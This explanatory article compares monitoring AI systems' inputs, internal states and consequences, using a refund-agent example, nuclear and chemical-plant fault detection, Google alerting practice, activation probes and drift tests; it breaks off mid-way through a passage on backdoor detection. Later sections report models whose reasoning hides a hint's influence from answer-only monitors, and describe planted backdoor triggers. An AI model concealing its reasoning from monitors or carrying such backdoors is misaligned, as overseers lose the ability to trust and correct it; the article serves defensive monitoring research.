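# Monitoring inputs versus monitoring consequences for catching AI failures

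## What is the difference between monitoring inputs, internal states and consequences?

Monitoring an AI system means gathering evidence while it is in use to judge whether something has gone wrong or soon will. When conventional software fails, it often crashes or logs an error, but a machine learning system usually keeps returning well-formed answers without any such sign, and some of those answers are wrong. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, call this failing silently. They held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. One participant described a filter that wrongly excluded a quarter of the team's data for a few months before anyone noticed.

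Because such failures are not obvious, the people who run a system have to choose where to look. They can look early, at its inputs and internal states, for signs that a failure is likely, or later, at its outputs and their effects, for signs of coming harm. Inputs are available immediately, but a strange input often does no harm. Monitoring consequences tracks what people care about, but it may detect harm too late to prevent it.

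### The chain from input to harm

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, meaning a language model that can operate software tools, to handle refund requests. The agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which 1% are wrong. Each decision goes through the same steps, and a monitor can check any of them. First, a customer's message arrives with the order record. The model processes both, computing a long series of internal numbers and perhaps writing out some reasoning, and produces a decision. If the decision is to pay, the agent books the refund in the retailer's ledger, and the money goes out 24 hours later.

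| Link in the chain | In the refund example | What a monitor there can read |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message and the order record | Wording, missing fields, likeness to earlier requests |
| Internal state | The model's internal numbers and written reasoning | Patterns that accompanied wrong decisions in the past |
| Output | The decision to refund a certain sum | The sum and the stated reason |
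| Action | The booking in the ledger | Whether the booking matches the order and the returned goods |
| State of the world | Money in the customer's account | Bank records and customer disputes |
| Harm | Money lost, or an honest customer refused | Audits of past decisions |

Leest and colleagues describe real systems in much the same order. Outside events shape how customers behave, data pipelines turn that behaviour into model inputs, the model turns inputs into predictions, decision rules turn predictions into actions, and actions have outcomes. Their initial descriptive model stopped at actions, and they added outcomes because practitioners kept bringing them up. Teams in six of the seven sessions tracked summary figures for predictions, such as the share of positive answers. Teams in five sessions tracked the inputs served to the model, in four they tracked actions, and in four they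 tracked outcomes. *Proactive Fault Management* (Salfner, 2012) describes a similar chain for computer servers, from hidden faults through symptoms and logged errors to failures that users can observe.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and divided a working system into five layers: data preparation, the model itself, the agent's planning and tool use, the computing infrastructure, and the business process that uses the results. No source covered all five layers, and only eight covered four. These gaps matter most for agents, because an agent can reach a correct final answer through an unsafe action, and a monitor that checks only the answer will miss that action.

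### Three kinds of monitor

An *input monitor* checks what reaches the AI system, before or while the system processes it. It may apply a fixed rule (no refund requests without an order number) or compare the new input with the model's training data, as in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that engineers can build this kind of monitor independently of the model. However, a monitor built this way has trouble predicting which inputs that particular model will get wrong. The researchers also warn that some unusual inputs are safe and some familiar ones are dangerous.

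An *internal-state monitor* checks what happens inside the model. It can use the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for a given input, which a small classifier called an activation probe reads. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes a design for agents in which one probe estimates whether the task calls for a tool and another estimates how risky the next tool call is. Before the agent acts, the system allows the call, sends it for review or blocks it. Without the probes, a wrong or missing tool call becomes visible only after execution, in logs or output checks.

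Written reasoning, or chain of thought, also counts here as internal state because of its role in the computation, although it is text and looks like output. *Reasoning models*, which produce long reasoning before they answer, can use the text as working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says it can serve as latent variables, which are intermediate results that later steps depend on. The text also exists before the model acts, which is why *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes it as a monitoring surface. Like the activations of any single layer, it is an incomplete record.

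*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested models with misleading hints. A monitor that read only the visible answer missed 55.4% of the cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence. For two of the models it missed more than 90%, though cut-off outputs explain a little of the gap for one of them. In 11.8% of cases the model did not acknowledge the influence, and the paper recommends reading activations for these. Some newer models carry their reasoning forward as numbers instead of writing it out. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared monitors on both kinds of model, using mathematics problems and question answering. How well the monitors worked depended more on the task and the degree of access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in words. This is a fair argument for treating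 text and activations as two views of the same thing.

A *consequence monitor* checks whether outputs, actions or the state of the world are harmful or leading to harm. Examples include a filter that blocks dangerous answers and a rule that stops any refund larger than the original payment. A classifier's confidence score arrives with its answer, but it belongs with internal state because it measures the model's certainty rather than the harm the answer might do.

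Consequences can be hard to observe even after a long wait. Leest and colleagues heard from teams whose interventions prevented them from seeing what would have happened otherwise. If a system intervenes early with an at-risk patient, for example, nobody finds out whether that patient would have returned to hospital without the intervention. Some teams leave a small share of cases alone and watch what happens. Others cannot, because regulation forbids it or a missed case would be too serious.

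### A difference of degree

A model's output is a consequence of the model but also a cause of what follows, so whether a check on it comes early or late depends on what is being protected. A refund decision comes late for an engineer who looks after the model and early for an accountant who looks after the bank balance. In some companies, one model's output feeds a decision rule whose result feeds another model, so a check on the first model's output is also a check on the second model's input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies runway detection in images taken during landing, mainly separates checks that run before the model from checks that need the model to have processed the image, wholly or in part. The second group includes checks on both internal features and the finished output. This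 grouping suits the paper's purpose, which is to reject inputs that this particular model gets wrong (*out-of-model-scope*, or OMS, inputs), but it is too coarse for comparing early signs with approaching harm.

"Upstream" and "downstream" simply mean earlier and later in the causal chain. How closely a signal relates to harm depends on its place in that chain. Naveed and colleagues distinguish the property a team cares about from a proxy for it. For example, a team can see a shift in the model's predictions without knowing any true outcomes, but the shift does not establish that the predictions have become worse. Practitioners told Leest and colleagues that they cannot judge whether a fault matters when only an upstream alarm goes off, and cannot tell what caused the alarm when only a downstream one does.

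### How to measure a monitor

Most monitors turn what they read into a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a *threshold*. The *detection rate* is the share of real failures that raise an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Salfner notes that the extremes are useless, because a threshold that no score can reach makes both rates zero and one that every score passes makes both 100%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are failures, which is 1% for the refund agent. It determines how many harmless cases could cause false alarms for each failure the monitor might catch.

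*Detection delay* is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of a fault and the alarm. *Time left to act* runs from the alarm to the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm. The process industries use other names for the same pair. *Alarm Response Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial plant users, is the time from when a process becomes abnormal to the start of the alarm. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* is the time from the alarm to when someone must act to prevent the consequences.

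The delay and the response must fit within the same limited time, so a longer delay leaves less time to respond. For cars, the safety standard ISO 26262 defines this limit as the *fault tolerant time interval*, the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A vehicle's safety mechanisms must both detect the fault and react within it. Engineers can record definitively when a fault occurred, but *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) observes that current practice leaves the onset of the hazard to subjective judgement. For the refund agent, the deadline is easy to identify because it is the moment of payment.

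An input monitor may raise its alarm before the model has made any mistake, in which case the relevant measure is the time left to act. A long warning is of little use if most alarms are false. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) tested methods that predict failures of graphics processors in industrial computing clusters. Its own method, Falcon, gave median warnings of about 17 to 36 hours, depending on the fault, for the failures it detected. A competing method caught every instance of one type of fault, but fewer than 5% of its alarms for that fault were correct, and few operators would keep taking machines out of service in response.

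### One case or many

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are defined for a monitor that judges each case separately, but some faults show only across many cases. Suppose the retailer changes its returns policy and the agent keeps applying the old one. The share of wrong refunds slowly rises, though no single request looks more unusual than before. A lasting change like this, in inputs or in outcomes, is called *drift*, and detecting it is a different statistical problem from judging single cases.

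Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate it with a stream of random numbers whose average moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, while their standard deviation stays at 1. Nobody can see the shift by eye. A Shewhart chart, a standard tool of factory quality control, compares only the latest observation with a limit, and it performs poorly on small shifts because it throws the past away. The CUSUM procedure (for "cumulative sum") keeps a running total:

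$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n))$$

Here $\ell(X_n)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the new observation's probability after the change to its probability before. The total stays near zero until the change and then starts to climb. With the threshold at 2, the alarm in their example came 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have come much sooner, but there would also have been a false alarm at observation 112. Sixty observations take two months at one reading a day and one second at sixty readings a second, so it often makes sense to measure delay in observations instead of time.

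The term "false-alarm rate" has a different meaning in statistical change detection. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) uses "average run length to false alarm" for the average number of observations before an alarm when no change has occurred. Xie and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as one divided by that number. This rate measures how often a stream produces alarms when nothing has changed, so it is not directly comparable to the share of harmless refunds that a monitor stops.

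Case-by-case monitoring and drift monitoring both work at any link in the chain. The retailer can score a single request or chart the mix of requests week by week, and it can check a single booking or chart the share of refunds that customers dispute. A drift alarm doesn't identify which refund to stop, while a case-by-case monitor can keep stopping individual refunds without anyone noticing that wrong ones have become more common.

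### One wrong refund, four checks

The retailer has four checks. An input monitor scores how much each request differs from earlier ones. A probe reads the model's activations before the agent books anything. A ledger check runs between the booking and the payment 24 hours later. Customer disputes and audits reveal the true outcome after 30 days.

A customer who bought a kettle and a coffee machine in one order returns the kettle and asks for a refund. The agent refunds the whole order. The input monitor doesn't flag the message because it is short and polite, includes a valid order number, and resembles thousands of messages from other customers. The probe's score is higher than usual but below the threshold. A lower threshold would have blocked this refund, but also some correct ones.

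The agent books the refund. The ledger check then compares the sum with the goods the warehouse has received, and raises an alarm because they include a kettle but no coffee machine. The detection delay is the time from the agent's decision, where the fault began, to this alarm. The time left to act is the rest of the 24 hours, which a clerk uses to correct the sum.

If the warehouse had scanned the parcel as a complete return, the ledger check would have found a match and the payment would have gone out. A customer who has received too much has little reason to open a dispute, so the error would probably go unnoticed until an audit. An alarm after 30 days comes too late to stop the payment, but the retailer does learn from it that the decision was wrong. Without that information, nobody could work out the detection rate of the other three checks.

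## What did power plants and computer services learn about watching causes and symptoms?

Nuclear plants, chemical works and computer services have had both kinds of monitor for decades, but the theory behind choosing between them is older than most of that experience. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) compared two ways of keeping something important, such as a temperature or an animal's water supply, within safe limits.

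### Acting on the disturbance or on the error

A mouse that runs from an approaching cat may reach its hole before the cat strikes and avoid harm altogether. A water bath's thermostat, by contrast, can't respond to a cold flask lowered into the bath until the water begins to cool. Engineers call reacting to a disturbance before it has an effect *feedforward* control, and reacting to the effect *feedback* control.

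Feedforward demands a lot of knowledge. The regulator has to tell disturbances apart, have a suitable response to each, and finish responding before the outcome is settled. Ashby's law of requisite variety puts a limit on what it can achieve. Suppose there are nine possible disturbances and three possible responses, and any one response gives a different outcome for each disturbance. However well the regulator chooses, at least three different outcomes will still occur, because nine divided by three is three. With variety measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law reads

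$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

where $V_D$ is the variety of the disturbances, $V_R$ that of the responses and $V_O$ that of the outcomes. Conant and Ashby (1970) later proved, under broad conditions, that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. In other words, it must contain a model of that system. An input monitor for the refund agent faces the same demand, since it needs some knowledge of which requests lead this agent astray.

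Feedback requires less knowledge of causes. The thermostat turns on the heater whether a flask, a draught or an open door has cooled the water, so its designer never had to list the possible causes. But feedback can never be perfect, because the regulator receives information about a disturbance only through the error in the temperature. The more closely it holds the water to the right temperature, the less information it receives, and if it held the temperature exactly, it would receive none and could not correct for disturbances.

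Imperfect control is often good enough, because many harms come in degrees. An animal that finds water when half dehydrated suffers but survives. Ashby says that small errors supply the information needed to prevent great ones. Learning from errors this way works only if the first error is survivable and the correction arrives before the damage is complete. The refund agent meets both conditions during the 24 hours before payment. If the agent paid customers instantly, the same ledger check would detect errors only after the money was lost.

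Ashby also describes an intermediate case, where the regulator measures the system the disturbance is acting on, without waiting for the final effect. An internal-state monitor is in roughly that position.

### What the operators at Three Mile Island watched

In a pressurised water reactor, water carries heat away from the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, part water and part steam, maintains the pressure. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that operators learned to keep watching the water level in this tank. A high level meant the system had enough water, and a low one meant it needed more.

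At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a minor malfunction in equipment that purified water for the steam system at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, caused the reactor to shut down. A relief valve opened to let off pressure. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and more than a third of the reactor's coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. A light on the control panel went out when the valve lost the electric power that held it open, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

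Meanwhile, the water level in the pressurizer rose because steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water towards the open valve. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were supplying more, and part of the core melted.

Watching symptoms instead of guessing at causes would not have been enough, because the water level that misled the operators was itself a symptom. They needed to know whether water covered the core. The level in the pressurizer normally indicated this well, but a leak at the top of that tank made it misleading. The light had a similar weakness, since it showed the state of the valve's power supply and not the position of the valve. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later pointed to other instruments that could have revealed the leak, including the drains in the containment building and the pressure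 in the tank that collected the escaping coolant. The reactor's pressure reading would also have shown that the coolant was partly steam, if anyone had attended to it. People from outside eventually worked out the right response.

### From naming the accident to restoring safety functions

The emergency procedures of the time were *event-oriented*. Operators first had to work out which accident they were facing and then follow the instructions for it, so a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong instructions. In 1982, NUREG-0899, the NRC's guidelines for writing emergency procedures, prescribed a *function-oriented* approach. Operators check a short list of safety functions, such as keeping the core cooled and keeping radioactive material inside the containment building. When one of them is failing, they act to restore it, whether or not they know the cause. This would have helped at Three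 Mile Island. The core would have stayed covered if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, even if nobody had found the stuck valve.

The guidelines still let operators diagnose an event and respond to it directly when it is obvious or urgent, as when a steam generator tube ruptures. These thin tubes separate the reactor's radioactive water from the water that becomes steam for the turbines, so a break can let radioactive water escape the containment building. Pumping in more water keeps the core cool but also feeds the leak, so operators have to identify the damaged generator and isolate it. They keep checking the safety functions as they do this. If their diagnosis is wrong, one of those functions will probably fail to recover, giving them reason to reconsider.

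The NRC soon made the change compulsory. According to its *Task HF4*, a December 1982 supplement required each plant to submit a package of material for upgrading its procedures.

### Different accidents with the same symptoms

Function-oriented procedures also have a weakness. Wood-Leaver and Associates' *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines. Volume I*, a study for the US government, accepted that they could work in theory. But it warned that if operators attend to only a few safety functions, quite different accidents may look alike to them, and they may then be unsure what is happening and respond badly.

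Its proposed remedy was to work through the possible accidents in advance with *operator action event trees*. *Operator Action Event Trees for the Zion 1 Pressurized Water Reactor* (Brown, VonHerrmann and Quilliam, 1982), from the same firm, showed how to build them. The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a small break in a coolant pipe, and lists the safety functions the plant must perform. The analyst then lists the systems that perform those functions, and the tree branches wherever a system may work or fail. The analyst also adds the points at which an operator must or could act. For each resulting state of the plant, the analyst uses computer simulations of the reactor to record which failures produce it, what the operator should do, and which readings would reveal it.

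The first version of a tree is often too coarse. A branch labelled "loss of coolant" is little use, because the right action and the visible symptoms both depend on the size and location of the break. The analyst then splits the branch and repeats the exercise until each state has clear symptoms and a clear response. If the simulations leave real doubt about how a reading will behave, Brown and colleagues advise against relying on it as a key symptom. Such a rule might have removed the pressurizer level from the operators' short list.

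The method also had limits. The Zion trees covered only some accidents, because the plant had no full risk assessment and some of the necessary simulations did not exist. The analysts asked for more simulations before anyone derived unambiguous accident signatures. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency-procedure guidelines. Volume II*, by Wood-Leaver and Associates, applied the trees to guidelines for Westinghouse reactors while the instructions for restoring each function were still incomplete, so it could only specify what those instructions would have to contain.

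Shared symptoms are harmless when the same response suits both accidents. For example, a sudden rise in disputed refunds could come from an outdated returns policy or from organised fraud, and the retailer can hold payments while it investigates either one. The trees are most useful for finding pairs of failures that look the same but need opposite treatment.

### When to wake an engineer

Large computer services fail far more often than reactors, but their failures are less dangerous. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide by the engineers who run the company's services, defines a symptom as what is broken and a cause as why. Error pages on a website are a symptom, and the cause may be a database that refuses connections. If strangers can read private files, the cause may be a software update that removed the access rules.

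The guide is mainly about *pages*, the urgent alerts that interrupt an engineer. Google advises spending much more effort on catching symptoms than causes, and worrying about causes only when they are very definite and very imminent. The main reason is that an engineer can respond with urgency only a few times a day. After too many pages, people start to skim or ignore them, and they may miss the one that matters. Google therefore wants every page to require prompt action and some thought. It rules out alerts that go off merely because "something seems a bit weird", except in security audits of narrowly defined components. Many input monitors for AI systems would fail this test because they measure only weirdness.

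Another reason is that alerts about causes are hard to maintain, because they depend on how the parts of a system fit together, and Google's engineers rebuild those parts all the time. The engineers had only limited success with rules that suppress one alert when another explains it, and they use such rules mostly for very stable parts of the system. As with the refund decision, whether something counts as a cause or a symptom also depends on who is looking. A slow database is a symptom to the team that runs it and a cause to the team whose website depends on it.

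Two cases in the guide show the harm that bad alerts can do. In its early days, Gmail alerted its engineers whenever its scheduler dropped a task. There were many thousands of tasks, each serving a fraction of a percent of users, and the team could not keep up. This is a clear example of too many alerts about causes. Bigtable, a storage service, is a less clear example. Its performance target was based on the average result for a simulated, well-behaved customer. The team got emails when the service approached the limit and pages when it exceeded the limit. The slowest 5% of requests worsened the average so often that the engineers received too many alerts and often missed the few problems that did affect users. They stopped the emails, temporarily set an easier target based on the 75th percentile of response times, and used the time they saved to repair the underlying faults.

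Those Bigtable alerts measured response time, which is a symptom, but the team still got false alarms because the threshold was set at the wrong level and the average was a poor guide to what users experienced.

Google also admits that symptom alerts have limits, calling checks from outside the system "fairly useless" for problems that are imminent but have not begun. Finding those requires measurements from inside, which can be used to forecast, for example, that a database will fill its disk in four hours. An engineer can act on that forecast, and harm is nearly certain if nobody does. Google also counts losing the last spare machine as an imminent problem, although users notice nothing. These exceptions resemble the ruptured tube in the nuclear guidelines, where the cause is clear and urgent enough to act on directly.

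All this is one company's account of its own practice, some of which the guide calls "aspirational", and it gives no measured detection or false-alarm rates. It also comes from systems whose failures are often easy to detect. A server that cannot answer usually returns an error code, which is easy to count. Google notes that a server may also report success but deliver the wrong content, which only end-to-end tests can detect. An AI system that fails silently normally fails in this second way, so someone has to build a monitor that can detect the symptom before any rule about symptoms can apply.

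### How a controller hides a fault

Chemical plants also have automatic controllers that continuously correct errors, which removes the evidence that something is wrong. The refund agent will share this difficulty. Ashby explains the effect with two water baths tested for a day. The better bath keeps its temperature steady, so its temperature record doesn't show the draughts and cold flasks it had to cope with. Similarly, passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot don't notice that the air is gusty.

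Suppose the water cooling a reactor arrives warmer than it should. The reactor begins to heat up, the controller opens the cooling valve further, and the temperature returns to its target. After that, a temperature alarm stays silent, even though the fault is still there and the valve has less room left to open when the next disturbance comes.

The usual response in process control is to monitor many variables together. Engineers record normal operation and apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables that account for most of the normal variation. They then compute two numbers for each new reading. *Hotelling's T²* measures how far the reading lies from the average along those main combinations:

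$$T^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $p$ is the number of combinations kept, $t_i$ is the reading's position along combination $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the normal variance in that direction. Dividing by the variance means that a large movement counts for little where large movements are common. The *squared prediction error*, also called Q, measures what the main combinations leave out:

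$$Q = \sum_{j} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

where $x_j$ is the measured value of variable $j$ and $\hat{x}_j$ is its value as reconstructed from the main combinations alone. Take two temperatures that normally rise and fall together. If both go far above their usual range but stay in step, T² is large. If one rises a little while the other falls a little, Q is large, although each value may look normal by itself. Neither number measures harm. Both measure how unusual the state of the plant is, which puts them closer to input and internal-state monitors than to consequence monitors.

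### Missed faults in a simulated plant

Researchers compare such methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a chemical plant with five main units, including a reactor and a condenser. In *Fault detection in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark process*, Rato and Reis (2013) used 52 of its variables, including the valve settings, and 21 different faults. Each run lasted 48 hours, with a reading every three minutes, and the fault began after eight hours. Theoretical alarm limits can give different methods very different numbers of false alarms, so Rato and Reis adjusted each limit until 1% of readings from a fault-free run crossed it. At that rate, each statistic would still produce about five false alarms a day.

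Besides T² and Q, they tested their own method, which forecasts each reading from earlier ones and monitors the forecast errors. The table gives the share of readings during a fault on which each statistic failed to raise an alarm, calculated from their detection rates. The last column shows one of their method's two statistics.

| Fault | T² | Q | Forecast errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of two feed components jumps | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
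| Reactor cooling water changes temperature | 78.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Condenser cooling water changes temperature | 74.3% | 78.3% | 0.1% |
| Temperature of feed C varies at random | 63.3% | 84.6% | 4.4% |
| Condenser cooling valve sticks | 96.5% | 99.3% | 61.5% |
| Temperature of feed D jumps | 96.4% | 99.4% | 97.9% |

These are shares of each fault's readings, so a fault that triggers an alarm on only a quarter of them has still triggered one. For a fault that causes alarms almost all the time, the figures also give the longest possible detection delay. T² missed about seven of the 800 readings after the feed ratio jumped. Even if all seven came at the start, the first alarm came on the eighth reading, within about 24 minutes. Q missed four, so its longest possible delay is about 15 minutes.

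The two cooling-water faults show the effect of feedback. When the reactor's cooling water changed temperature, T² missed most readings and Q caught nearly all of them. This is probably because the controller restored the reactor's usual temperature with an unusual valve setting, which changed the relation between the values while each still looked ordinary. When the condenser's cooling water changed, T² and Q both raised alarms at first, then returned to normal while the fault continued. In total, T² flagged only about ten of the 40 hours. Rato and Reis warn that this can lead operators to wrongly conclude that the plant has recovered. Their own statistics stayed above the limit throughout, so the data still contained evidence of the fault after T² and Q had returned to normal.

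Some faults were barely detectable. When the temperature of feed D jumped, T² raised an alarm on 3.6% of readings and Q on 0.6%, when 1% would be expected with no fault. In *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques*, Bin Shams, Budman and Duever applied T² to running totals of the relevant variables and detected three faults that earlier methods had missed, but only "with significant delay". In *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, Chiang and Braatz (2003) instead added knowledge of which variables drive which others. Their measures can miss fewer faults than principal component analysis when variables depart from their averages only temporarily, or when only their variability changes. Here again, knowing more about how the system works made detection earlier or more reliable.

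A fault that the controller fully corrects may do no harm for a long time, but missing it still matters because each correction uses up some of the controller's capacity, and harm can arrive suddenly once none is left. It is therefore worth monitoring how much the controller is correcting. In a chemical plant, that means monitoring valve settings as well as temperatures. In a computer service, it means monitoring the number of retries, and Google lists failures hidden by retries among the problems that only measurements from inside the system can reveal.

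The retailer's clerks are a feedback controller too. The agent makes ten wrong decisions a day. Suppose that all ten are overpayments, that the ledger check catches every one, and that the clerks can correct 15 a day. The retailer loses nothing. If a change in the returns policy raises the number of overpayments to 14, it still loses nothing, and a monitor that tracks only lost money gives no alarm. At 20 a day, five overpayments go out every day. A daily count of the clerks' corrections would have shown the rise from ten to 14 while the clerks could still correct every overpayment.

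## How can inputs and internal states show that an AI system may fail?

A daily count of corrections shows a problem only after the agent has made its decisions. To stop a wrong refund before the agent books it, the retailer needs evidence from the request or from inside the model. The most direct approach is to list the conditions the agent is meant to work under and check each request against them.

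### Rules about operating conditions

Engineers call those conditions the *operational design domain*, or ODD, a term from automated driving. The ODD of the aircraft landing system that Dario and colleagues studied includes six numerical ranges. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away along its track and may roll by at most 10 degrees to either side. Other sensors would supply these values in flight, so a monitor could reject a camera image before the model processes it.

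Rules like these are explicit, so they are easier to verify and certify than anything learned from data. But a rule only works for a condition that somebody thought of and that the system can measure. The landing system's domain also required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the images came without weather or lighting data. People also tend to choose machine learning for tasks whose conditions nobody can fully specify. Even the training data may not match the design. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images lay inside the six ranges.

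The retailer could require an order number, a purchase within the past year and a message in English. The customer who returned only the kettle satisfies all three rules.

### Scoring how unusual an input is

Out-of-distribution detection uses the training data as its standard, so nobody has to list the conditions. In a simple version, Dario and colleagues measured four properties of each image, such as its brightness and how many edges it contained, and flagged an image if any of the four was more extreme than nearly all the training images. Checking properties one at a time misses odd combinations of ordinary values. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes combinations into account:

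$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of measurements for the new input, and $\mu$ is the average of those measurements in the reference data. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each measurement varies and how they vary together.

Suppose the retailer measures two things about each request, the price of the order and the sum the customer asks for. Orders average 60 pounds and requested refunds average 50, each with a standard deviation of 20 pounds. The two have a correlation of 0.8, because people who spent more usually ask for more back. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two measurements expressed as standard deviations from their averages, the formula becomes

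$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 1.6\,z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{0.36}$$

One customer paid 100 pounds and wants 90 back. Both figures are two standard deviations above average, and $D^2$ is about 4.4. Another paid 80 pounds, one standard deviation above average, and wants 30 back, one standard deviation below. Each figure is closer to its average than the first customer's, but $D^2$ is 10 because large orders rarely go with small refunds. If the measurements follow a bell-shaped distribution, 1% of ordinary requests have a $D^2$ above 9.2. A monitor that uses this threshold flags the second customer but not the first, even though the second may be returning one of two items.

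This is the same calculation as Hotelling's T² in a chemical plant, with every combination of variables kept. For images and text, raw pixels or words make poor measurements, so many detectors compute the distance from the model's activations instead. These detectors are internal-state monitors, although researchers often still call them OOD detectors. Dario and colleagues want to reserve that term for checks on the input alone, because strange activations may come from a strange input or from the model misinterpreting an ordinary one, and the score doesn't show which.

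### Comparing two samples of inputs

Scoring inputs one at a time may miss a gradual change in the overall mix of inputs. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is trained in summer and later has to detect people in winter clothes. Engineers can detect this kind of drift by comparing a recent sample of inputs with an older one.

A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Suppose the retailer takes 1,000 requests from the month in which it tested the agent and 1,000 from this week. For every possible message length, it works out what share of each sample is that short or shorter. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

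$$K = \max_x \left|F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)\right|$$

If 40% of the old messages and 48% of the new ones have 50 words or fewer, $K$ is at least 8 percentage points. When two samples of this size come from the same distribution, $K$ exceeds about 7.3 points only 1% of the time, so the retailer would conclude that the mix has changed.

This conclusion doesn't show whether the change matters. With 100,000 requests in each sample, a gap of about 0.7 points would trigger an alarm, but such a small change in message length would hardly affect the agent. Testing many properties also makes false alarms more likely. If the retailer tests 50 unrelated properties at the 1% level, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Testing each property separately also misses changes in how properties combine. To catch these, the retailer can train a small classifier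 to tell old requests from new ones. If the classifier does clearly better than guessing on requests it wasn't trained on, the two samples differ.

None of these tests would detect the outdated returns policy, no matter how large the samples, because the new policy changed the correct answers but not the requests.

### Training a probe on known mistakes

The methods described so far need no examples of failure. An activation probe usually needs them, but it can be used to look for signs of the particular mistakes that people care about.

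The retailer would begin with past decisions that auditors have marked as right or wrong. It runs each request through the model again and records the activations at one chosen layer, typically thousands of numbers, as a vector $h$. Training then finds a vector of weights $w$, with one weight for each activation, and the probe's score is the weighted sum

$$s = w \cdot h = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots$$

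A simple way to get the weights is to subtract the average activations for right decisions from the average for wrong ones. Suppose there are only two activations, averaging (1, 3) for right decisions and (3, 2) for wrong ones. The weights are then (2, −1). A typical right decision scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, and a typical wrong one scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4. More often, engineers use *logistic regression*, which adjusts the weights step by step until the scores predict the auditors' labels as well as possible.

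Finally, the retailer scores audited decisions that were not used in training and uses their scores to choose a threshold based on how many false alarms it can accept. Suppose it chooses 3. If the overpaid refund for the kettle produced activations of (2.2, 2.4), its score is 2, which is well above the score of a typical right decision but too low to raise an alarm.

Once trained, a probe takes very little extra computation to run, because the model has already computed the activations. However, its accuracy depends on the labelled examples. If every known mistake was an overpayment, the probe may fail to detect wrongful refusals. It may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanied past mistakes, such as a product that was on sale during the month the auditors examined.

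### Asking whether the usual reason applies

Suppose an AI agent normally approves a refund because the records show that the goods were returned. One day it approves a refund because a phrase in the message triggers a habit it picked up in training. The request and the decision may both look ordinary, and nobody has a labelled example of this failure. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to catch such cases by checking whether the model produced its output for the usual internal reasons.

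The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Its example is a diamond in a vault, with cameras watching it and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In a set of trusted examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. On a new input, the model again predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, but this time because a thief has tampered with them. ARC proposes explaining, in terms of the model's computation, why it predicts a diamond in the trusted examples, and then testing whether that explanation also covers the new input.

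This differs from OOD detection because a model may handle an unusual input in the normal way or an ordinary input in an unusual way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a circuit that takes three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It outputs 1 if $b$ is at least as large as both $a$ and $c$, which happens about a third of the time, and also if $a$ equals $c$, which almost never happens. The output alone doesn't show which condition produced it. A proof that covers the first condition makes it possible to tell them apart.

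ARC proposed testing the idea on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a particular input, called the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a game. The attacker starts with a function that answers yes or no. One input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker must change the function's answer on the trigger while changing no more than a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of all its answers. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must work out which.

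With unlimited computing power, the defender can use examples of the function's answers to predict what the original would say about the input it received. It repeats this with fresh examples, takes a majority vote, and suspects a backdoor if the vote disagrees with the actual answer. The highest probability of success that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

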